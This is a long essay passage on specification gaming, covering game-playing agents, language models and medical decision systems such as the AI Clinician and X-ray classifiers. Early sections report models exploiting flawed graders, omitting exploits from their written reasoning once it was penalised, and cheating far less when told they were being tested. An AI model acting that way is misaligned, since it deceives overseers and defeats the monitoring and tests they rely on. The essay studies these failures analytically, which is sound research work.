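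The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without any built-in search. They used probes to show that its activations represented, for each square, the direction in which it was going to move and push the boxes. When they altered these activations, the agent followed the altered plan. This shows that the agent uses the information, which a probe alone can't establish.

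Someone can predict this agent's play several moves ahead by reading its network, which is an exception to the claim that nobody can read a learned policy. But Sokoban has simple rules, and the researchers knew what a plan should look like. It is much less obvious what to search for in a network that plays Go.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in a position containing a ring with those in a nearly identical position where one changed stone broke the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few groups of units responded very differently. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same units. These results suggest where the error arises, but not what rule KataGo follows when it misjudges a ring. The researchers knew to compare these positions only because an adversary had already found the weakness.

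### Reading what a language model writes

Reasoning models seem easier to understand because they write out their reasoning in ordinary language. If a model writes that it plans to read the answer file, a person or another program can stop it. This works well in some cases. For example, one of the chess-playing models in the previous section wrote that it had found an engine and would use it.

A model's written reasoning helps predict its behavior only if it mentions the considerations that decide what the model does. Training can make the model leave these out more often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for exploits was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of its exploits that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

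*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to exploits became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with exploits became 26% more common in its solutions. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting much better. If the number of exploits also rose by 26%, there would have been about 46 unmentioned exploits at the end for every 11 at the start.

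The penalty acted on what the model wrote, so the easiest way to avoid it was to write less about exploits. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model wrote about exploits roughly as much throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change. The experiment was small and not part of any released model, so the percentages may not apply to Gemini 4. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

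Other kinds of training may have a similar effect. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* mentions a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs led to unfaithful reasoning, possibly because a model can keep its reasoning close to the original model's while changing only the few words or commands that earn the reward.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, rather than about the task. It found that metagaming had increased in several kinds of test, including games. Metagaming does no harm by itself, and people who read it can learn what the model expects the grader to reward. But OpenAI warns that models may stop writing this reasoning in a readable form.

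A model's ability to control its written reasoning can also go unnoticed. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro proved very good at this, but the benchmark that measures it did not exist when the model came out. Finding a plan to cheat in a model's written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but finding no such plan is much weaker evidence that the model isn't cheating.

### When the model is told it is a test

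Claude Fable 5.2's results complicate the problem of limited tests, because a language model may respond to signs that someone is testing it, and the test can then change the behavior it is meant to measure. KataGo, by contrast, plays a position the same way whether or not it comes from a test.

The line about a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but it cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 may be the first model whose cheating depends on whether someone tells it that it is being tested.

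This affects any overall cheating rate. Suppose a model recognises 80% of a benchmark's tasks as tests, and cheats in 7% of those and 34% of the rest. Its overall rate on the benchmark would be 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34%, or about 12%. If it never mistook ordinary use for a test, its rate there would be 34%, nearly three times as high. This assumes that recognising a test has the same effect as reading the added line, which nobody has shown.

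The experiment is also tentative, as peralice says. It used only one environment, which was an obvious trap, and peralice chose the line because it seemed the most telling of several changes tried in earlier work. The line may also have worked as an instruction. A model that learns that a benchmark measures its behaviour might reasonably infer that it should not cheat, just as the words "your own reasoning" stopped a model from using a chess engine. Either way, the rate with the line does not predict the rate without it.

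peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary programming task that happened to have a flawed grader, after raising the target score to make it hard to reach honestly. The model exploited the flaws. This is only one task, but it supports the view that the model's very low rates elsewhere came partly from recognising traps.

Some evidence also comes from audits in which an investigator uses tools to read a model's internal state, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, these readings linked awareness of a test to a choice that the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, including whether the behaviour got better or worse. A reader of the audit therefore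 can't tell how much to adjust the results.

Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That may be a real improvement, but the Fable result is a reason to check whether it persists when the tasks don't look like tests.

### Predicting the kind of failure

People can sometimes predict how a system will fail without being able to say when or with which moves. After Wang and colleagues published their attack, one could reasonably have guessed that the next successful attack would also involve a ring, and later ones usually did. Similarly, a designer who sees that an agent can collect a reward repeatedly should expect it to keep circling back for that reward, even if nobody can predict its exact route. This kind of prediction requires some knowledge of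 the reward and the training, but not of the weights.

It can still miss failures like the gift attack, which had nothing to do with rings. A remedy can also change which failure comes next. When Kouremetis used a stricter prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the software that ran the test. Someone who watched only for web searches would have overestimated how well the prompt worked.

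Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, tries to reduce the guesswork in such predictions. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait, such as a tendency to exploit flawed tests, more or less common during reinforcement learning. If developers could measure these pressures early in a run, they might be able to predict that a tendency will grow before it shows up in finished work. They would still have to decide which traits to measure. Before 2022, for example, nobody training a Go program had a reason to measure how it handled rings.

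## Medical systems that met the measure and missed the goal

The argument that specification gaming could harm patients has four premises. First, developers train medical systems on proxies, just as they train game-playing programs on scores. Second, a system can learn to do well on a proxy without achieving the intended goal. Third, designers can't foresee all the ways this can happen. Fourth, the resulting errors could injure patients, whereas a Go program that misjudges a ring of stones only loses a game.

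There is good evidence that medical systems rely on proxies. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that healthcare rarely offers a single, timely and uncontested reward. A program rewarded for short hospital stays may send patients home too early, and a reward for getting patients to take their pills doesn't measure whether the pills help. Zhao also warns that a mathematically optimal policy can still exploit whatever the reward leaves out.

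The other premises have patchier support. Pan and colleagues' diabetes result came from a simulation, and its true reward was debatable. Most treatment policies learned from hospital records have never been used to treat patients, so researchers know their flaws from the records rather than from harm to patients. The clearest evidence of unfair treatment in practice comes from a much simpler system that predicted costs.

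### The AI Clinician

The closest medical parallel to a game-playing program is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ damage. Doctors treat it partly with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels, but the doses they give vary widely.

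The system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions to a teaching hospital in Boston. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and collected 48 variables for each step, such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped the steps into 750 states. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, including none, giving 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days later and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99.

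The researchers built a simulated patient by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. They then used a standard algorithm to find the policy with the highest expected reward. They repeated this 500 times with different groupings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. They tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because those records did not cover the full 90 days.

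The researchers estimated that, on a scale from −100 to 100, the doctors' decisions in the test hospitals were worth 56.9 and the AI Clinician's 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave on average, and would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give roughly the recommended doses.

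The claimed benefit looks too large. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a formula for converting such values into death rates. If a fraction m of patients die and a typical stay lasts T steps, a policy is worth about

100 × γᵀ × (1 − 2m).

The Boston stays lasted about 14 steps, which makes γᵀ about 0.87. The doctors' 56.9 then corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in the test hospitals. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. This calculation is rough, but better doses of two treatments are very unlikely to save nearly everyone.

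### Six survivors out of six

One source of such optimism is that a policy learned from records can overvalue treatments that doctors have rarely tried. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and found an example. In one state, where patients' signs were mostly normal, doctors usually gave just enough fluid to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The rebuilt policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor.

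| Treatment | Survived | Died | Average reward, without discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' usual choice | 148 | 13 | 83.9 |
| Policy's choice | 6 | 0 | 100 |

Six survivors are very weak evidence. If the policy's choice made no difference, each patient would have had about a 92% chance of surviving, and all six would have survived about 60% of the time. Even if the choice were harmful and cut survival to 80%, all six would have survived about 26% of the time. The AI Clinician excluded treatments that doctors had tried fewer than five times in a state, but otherwise did not account for how many patients had received each treatment.

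Choosing among many treatments makes the problem worse. Suppose doctors have tried ten rare treatments on six patients each, and the true survival rate is 80% for all of them. The chance that at least one treatment has a perfect record is 1 − (1 − 0.26)¹⁰, or about 95%. A program that picks the highest average will then choose that treatment over a well-tested one with 92% survival. The program can go wrong in this way even if the designer specified the goal perfectly, because it maximises an estimate, and the highest estimates tend to be overestimates.

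Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system does not suggest treatments that doctors almost never gave. Doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where they chose it less often. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states where the recommendation was rarest, which made up 26% of the training data. They found that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment only 1.5% of the time, or for about six patients per state. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them.

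### Grading a policy on old records

Trying an unproven policy on patients would have been dangerous, so the AI Clinician's developers estimated its value from patients whose doctors had happened to act as it would have. Their method, a form of importance sampling, gives each patient a weight:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂) × …

Here μ is the doctors' policy and π is the new one. Each fraction compares how likely the two policies were to choose the treatment that the patient received at that step. If π would never have chosen one of those treatments, the patient's weight is zero. If doctors agree with the new policy half the time and a stay involves 13 decisions, only about one patient in 8,000 receives the treatment that the new policy would choose at every step.

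Gottesman and colleagues tested their own sepsis policy in this way. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average counted towards the estimate, and those patients' stays were less than a third as long as usual. The AI Clinician's developers avoided weights of zero by assuming that the policy would give its recommended treatment 99% of the time. But they split the remaining 1% among 24 other treatments, so a single mismatch still reduced a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

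The patients whose treatment matches a policy can also be unusual, which can make the policy's estimated results misleading. With one version of importance sampling, the policy that appeared to do best was never to give fluids or vasopressors. It matched only patients whom doctors had left untreated, and they tended to be less ill.

| Patients | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
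| Severely ill | 450 of 900 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, but anyone who looked only at the totals would think it tripled the rate. Researchers can adjust for the severity measures in the records, but not for things a doctor noticed and nobody wrote down.

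The low mortality among patients who received roughly the recommended doses is weak evidence for the same reason. Gottesman's team plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for two simple policies, one that recommended random doses and one that recommended no treatment. Both plots had the same U shape as the plot for the team's learned policy, with the fewest deaths where the gap was smallest. Three members of the team also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, which appeared about six months later.

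### The critics and the reply

Jeter and colleagues (2019) published the best-known critique of the AI Clinician, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained their own version and looked at the treatments it suggested for individual patients. They also found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' treatment decisions.

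Komorowski and colleagues replied that Jeter's team had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They said nobody could draw conclusions about the AI Clinician from one hand-picked patient in that model. They also stressed that their system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for use on patients. These fair points limit what Jeter's experiment can show about the original system.

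The reply is less convincing about the no-drug policy. Komorowski's team explained that importance sampling evaluates such a policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not benefit from the same bias, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That rules out one explanation for its high score, but the score could still be inflated in other ways. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) found that both the AI Clinician and the no-drug policy appeared to beat the doctors. For two of the typical patients it examined, the AI Clinician recommended a combination of doses that doctors had never given in such cases, so the records contained no direct evidence of what would happen.

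The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter's team wanted more attention to short-term targets such as blood pressure. Komorowski's team had chosen survival at 90 days because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output can lead to worse survival. They wrote that experienced doctors often remind junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy. The AI Clinician's stated objective was therefore unusually close to what most patients want, and its main problem was the quality of its estimates.

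### A flaw in the simulated patient

The simulated patient also had a flaw that resembles a bug in a game. The developers cut off each record after 20 steps and treated the patient as having moved straight to survival or death, even if the patient was still in intensive care. The states did not include how long a patient had been there. The model therefore gave critically ill patients some chance of leaving immediately and surviving, even near the start of a stay.

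When Ji and colleagues ran the policy in this simulation, 52.8% of the patients who went home and survived were still on vasopressors at their last step. The figure in the training records was 4.9%, and some of those patients may have come off the drugs earlier in the same four-hour step. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and monitor them before they leave intensive care. Ji's team also simulated the treatment of a man who had died of lung disease caused by advanced cancer and pneumonia. He survived every time, although the policy could only adjust his fluids and vasopressors.

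Komorowski's team had checked the simulation against the records and found a close match. The simulation predicted a death rate of 22.47% and an average stay of 14.5 steps, while the actual figures were 22.5% and 14.4 steps. But averages can hide this kind of error, and when Ji's team compared the full range of stay lengths, they found far too many short stays in the simulation.

Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* agent also learned from a faulty simulation, but they could test it in the real game, whereas the AI Clinician's developers could not safely test theirs on patients. It is also less clear whether the AI Clinician was exploiting the flaw, because the early discharges appeared even when Ji's team simulated the doctors' own decisions.

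The list of available actions can distort a policy too. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a program that could only decide when to put a patient on a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and the tube was the only care it could give. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

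Results like these support the premise that designers cannot foresee every gap. Gottesman's team also trained the same sepsis program several times on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The later versions agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, so a designer who does not know the starting point can hardly predict the program's advice.

### What later studies and trials add

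Patients in septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and it is unclear when doctors should add a second one, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (*JAMA*, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a policy on 3,608 patients in California to make one decision each hour, whether to start vasopressin. They evaluated it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

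The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, and doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier and while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. When doctors' actions matched the policy, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

The reward combined death in hospital, blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, blood lactate and an organ failure score. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so it can directly improve two of these five terms without making the patient more likely to survive. The policy also scored better than the doctors on the death term alone, so these direct effects cannot be the whole explanation. However, the link with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted the five terms equally,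 used two-hour steps or reduced the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. Zhao argues that such checks on the reward should be a central part of a study.

Kalimouttou's team did more than most to look for hidden bias. They checked whether following the policy was linked to an outcome it could not plausibly affect, and found no significant link. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it raised both the chance of matching the policy and the chance of death by a little over 45%. Sicker patients tend to receive vasopressin later in their illness, when they are already on higher doses of norepinephrine. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, therefore concludes that the severity of the sepsis when doctors start the drug matters more than the exact timing.

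The CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presents an association as cause and effect. In the article, critical-care specialist Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than doctors do. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found no significant reduction in deaths, according to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the study. Those trials did not test this policy's timing, so they do not refute it, but they give reason to expect a smaller benefit than the records suggest.

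Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) also tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. They randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to either less fluid and early vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. In both groups, the median patient spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was less common in the group given less fluid (0.6% compared with 5.0%). The trial did not test the AI Clinician itself, which adjusts doses for each patient and might do better or worse than a general rule. But the results do not support the idea that moving most patients towards less fluid and more vasopressor would save many lives.

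Direct tests in hospitals are still small. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an observational study at Imperial College London, where several of the AI Clinician's developers work. The study has an estimated 15 participants, far too few to measure an effect on deaths.

It may also be impossible to learn much better doses from existing records. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, found that knowing how doctors treated a patient did not significantly improve predictions of how severe the patient's sepsis would become, possibly because doctors treat similar patients too similarly for the records to reveal which treatment works best.

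### Health costs in place of health needs

A proxy can cause problems even when no AI is searching for a clever strategy. The best-known medical case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital.

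The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Cost seemed a reasonable measure of need because sick people generally cost more to treat. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

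The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new versions on the same data with different targets. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the algorithm's developer, they found that a target combining cost with health reduced one measure of the bias by 84%.

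The developers had specified the wrong target, and changing it helped a great deal. The difference between cost and need already existed in the hospital's spending, so the algorithm did not discover a loophole. Unlike the sepsis policies, this system was in use on real patients, though the study measured who qualified for help and not who became sicker without it. Zhao describes how this kind of mistake can reinforce itself. A group that receives fewer resources may show less benefit in later records, and a system trained on those records may then give that group even fewer resources.

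### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Image classifiers can learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from different hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which of these places an image came from with more than 99.9% accuracy, partly from markers that technicians put on the X-rays.

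Knowing the hospital therefore helped a great deal in guessing the diagnosis. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, a classifier trained on images from both hospitals picked out the one with pneumonia 93% of the time on new images from those hospitals, but only 82% of the time on images from a third. Ranking the images from the first two hospitals by hospital alone would have scored 86%.

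COVID-19 made the problem worse because researchers rushed to assemble data. Many took images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed that classifiers trained on such data relied on text markers and how patients were positioned. They looked very accurate on images from the original collections but did much worse on images from other hospitals.

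Unlike an agent looking for loopholes, a classifier that uses a shortcut doesn't act on its environment, try out strategies or influence which image comes next. Training adjusted its weights to reduce errors, and using the hospital marker was an easy way to do that. But as with the boat that circled in a lagoon, the developers' measure could not distinguish the method they wanted from the one they got. An even closer parallel is the CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the right because the coin had always been there.

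### Language models and exam questions

Medical language models can also score well because of how a test is designed. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answers to multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". A model that works out the diagnosis should choose this option, because none of the others fits. All the models tested scored lower on the altered questions, which suggests that the models had relied partly on recognising familiar answers. This is not conclusive, because people may also find questions in this form harder.

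Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from questions that were supposed to require them. Leading models often still chose the right answer, so their scores partly reflected clues in the wording. The models in both studies are now several generations old. They also behaved more like the X-ray classifiers than the chess-playing agents, which took deliberate steps to get moves from an engine.

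### How medicine differs from games

The hide-and-seek agents found box surfing by trial and error. A treatment policy usually learns from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment on patients, so it cannot discover exploits in the human body that way. It is more likely to exploit errors in its own estimates, such as the one caused by the six lucky survivors. Learning from records makes the policy less inventive, but also makes its mistakes harder to notice, because nobody can watch it in action.

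Developers also often freeze a medical model before hospitals use it. A frozen model does not keep learning new ways to raise its score, but it can still fail in unfamiliar situations, as KataGo did. Zhao notes that patients, staffing and standards of care change after hospitals introduce a system, and that a policy which changes treatment also changes the kinds of patient it is later applied to. A proxy that worked in the old records may then stop working even though the model is the same.

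The most important difference may be that a doctor can refuse the advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their sepsis model appeared to do better than doctors across all 6,928 patients. The advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments varied widely, the cases where doctors would most want help.

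The researchers then gave 228 critical-care physicians up to six difficult cases each, and a panel of five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have made an optimal choice 31.8% of the time. Physicians often improved on poor advice by choosing a slightly different dose, and a few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

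However, physicians who saw the model's recommendation chose that exact treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those who had not seen it, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Another group saw a list of treatments to avoid. When that list wrongly included good treatments, the share of physicians who chose one of the listed treatments fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

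## Whether a medical system must be understood to be trusted

Doctors can refuse a system's advice, but they need a way to tell when they should. They might look at how the system reached its conclusion, or rely on tests of how patients fare when doctors use it. People who work on medical AI disagree about whether good test results are enough. Both sides cite the same example, a group of models that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unusually likely to survive.

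### Why asthma looked protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

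The project also tested a program that wrote its predictions as plain rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often.

The records showed how patients did after treatment, but the hospitals wanted to know each patient's risk before deciding on treatment. Death under normal care was therefore a proxy for that risk, and a bad one for asthma patients. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that made the risk low.

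The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned a similar pattern about them. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change that weight by hand.

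### A model that people can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana's team returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that adds up a separate score for each fact about the patient:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at, and the model also has ten terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of −2.2 gives a risk of about 10%, and one extra point raises it to about 23%.

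The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers could remove it or redraw it. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data in the 1990s, so the readable model was about as accurate as the neural networks.

The new model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. The original project had not recognised either problem even though it had used readable models, so somebody still has to examine each term and notice when one looks suspicious.

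Correcting a term is also partly guesswork. If doctors remove the asthma term, the model treats asthma as having no effect on risk, but Caruana and colleagues say that asthma patients are at much higher risk without hospital care. The records can't show how much higher, because so few of these patients went without that care.

### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should not use an opaque model for an important decision if a readable one performs equally well. She thinks such a model can often be built. When the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or a laboratory result, simple and complex methods usually differ little in accuracy. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained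 much more by reading the results, correcting mistakes they found in the data and retraining the model.

Rudin also argues that explanations added to an opaque model cannot be completely faithful. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If their predictions match 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user may not know which. Even when the predictions match, the two models may be using different information. A model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again might use age and criminal history, while an explanation reproduces its predictions using race, which is correlated with both.

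Readability also makes it easier to account for what the model leaves out. A judge who can see that a risk score ignores the seriousness of the current crime knows to consider it separately. A doctor could do the same with a symptom that isn't in the record.

Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing to build. She suggests that, at a minimum, anyone introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate a readable alternative would be. This seems reasonable, because it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a measurement for the specific task.

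Rudin's evidence is strongest for data like the pneumonia records. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, consists of millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. Rudin says that researchers can build some forms of readability into image models without losing accuracy, but she accepts that readability is much harder to define for images.

### The case for relying on results

Opponents reply that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was wrong.

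If an opaque system finds more cancers than a readable one, choosing the readable one leaves some patients undiagnosed. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend readable systems but acknowledge critics' view that preferring them may be a "lethal prejudice". Doctors' judgment is also hard to inspect, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be what led them to a decision.

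On this view, the pneumonia models correctly predicted what they had been trained to predict, which was who would die given the usual care. They would have been dangerous only if hospitals had used them to answer a different question. Caruana takes a very similar position in his slides for *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), which describe the unedited model as correct for insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

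Both sides can therefore agree that developers should test a system for one specific use and hospitals should use it only for that. But someone has to notice when the data measure something other than what the hospital needs to know. In the pneumonia project, the researchers noticed because one of the methods produced a readable rule that any doctor would find strange.

### Would a trial have caught the asthma error?

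Testing the models on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care, so the prediction of low risk would have looked correct.

A randomised trial would have been a better test, because it could have measured what happened when the model influenced admissions. It could still have missed the error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model guides admissions for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have asthma. It leads doctors to send home 20 of them who would otherwise have gone to intensive care, and their risk of death rises from 5% to 25%. That adds four deaths. About 11% of the patients in the real dataset died, so a group of 1,000 would have around 110 deaths anyway, and that total could easily vary by ten through chance alone.

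If the model also helped some other patients, the trial might show a small overall benefit. Looking at the asthma patients separately would help, but the researchers would be comparing two or three deaths with six or seven, which is too few to draw a conclusion. They would also need a reason to single out asthma in advance.

Doctors in the trial might have ignored the advice to send asthma patients home. That would have protected the patients but made the model look safer than it was. Busier or less experienced staff at a hospital that adopted the model later might have followed the advice.

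A trial could have caught the error if it was very large, or if somebody investigated each death. But by then patients would have died from a mistake that researchers had found by reading one line. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They accept that explanations can't replace trials, but argue that because trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative, developers should use what they can learn about models to discard implausible ones before testing the rest.

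### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can help people study a model's general behaviour but cannot justify a decision about a single patient. Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that users often cannot tell whether such an explanation makes sense, and fall back on intuition.

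Heat maps, a common example, colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. If a map highlights a kidney, a doctor may assume that the system recognised the kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same place. Rudin points out that the maps for two quite different labels can look nearly the same. In her example, the highlighted areas meant to explain why a photo was labelled "husky" could equally explain the label "flute".

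*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* compared seven ways of making heat maps with human experts who marked the site of disease. All seven located disease significantly less well than the experts, and the best method had the most trouble with areas of disease that were small or had complicated shapes. A doctor can't tell from the map whether a poor match means that the map misrepresents the network or that the network used the wrong part of the image.

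Explanations can also make people less careful. The University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* reports Ghassemi's view that doctors may rely too much on advice that comes with an explanation. She cites an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its weights than when they could not. This is also a problem for Rudin's position, because the model with visible weights was readable.

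Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images. If the explanation is that a patient's weight and blood glucose raised the predicted risk, a doctor understands those terms and can compare them with the rest of the case. The distinction is fair, but a doctor who finds the explanation plausible still doesn't know whether it accurately describes how the system made its prediction. Ghassemi herself wants auditors to use explanations to look for flaws and biases. The researchers who questioned the asthma rule did roughly this, and they had more time than a doctor on a ward usually has.

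### A trial with more than 100,000 women

The best evidence for judging an opaque system by its results comes from breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in Sweden to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

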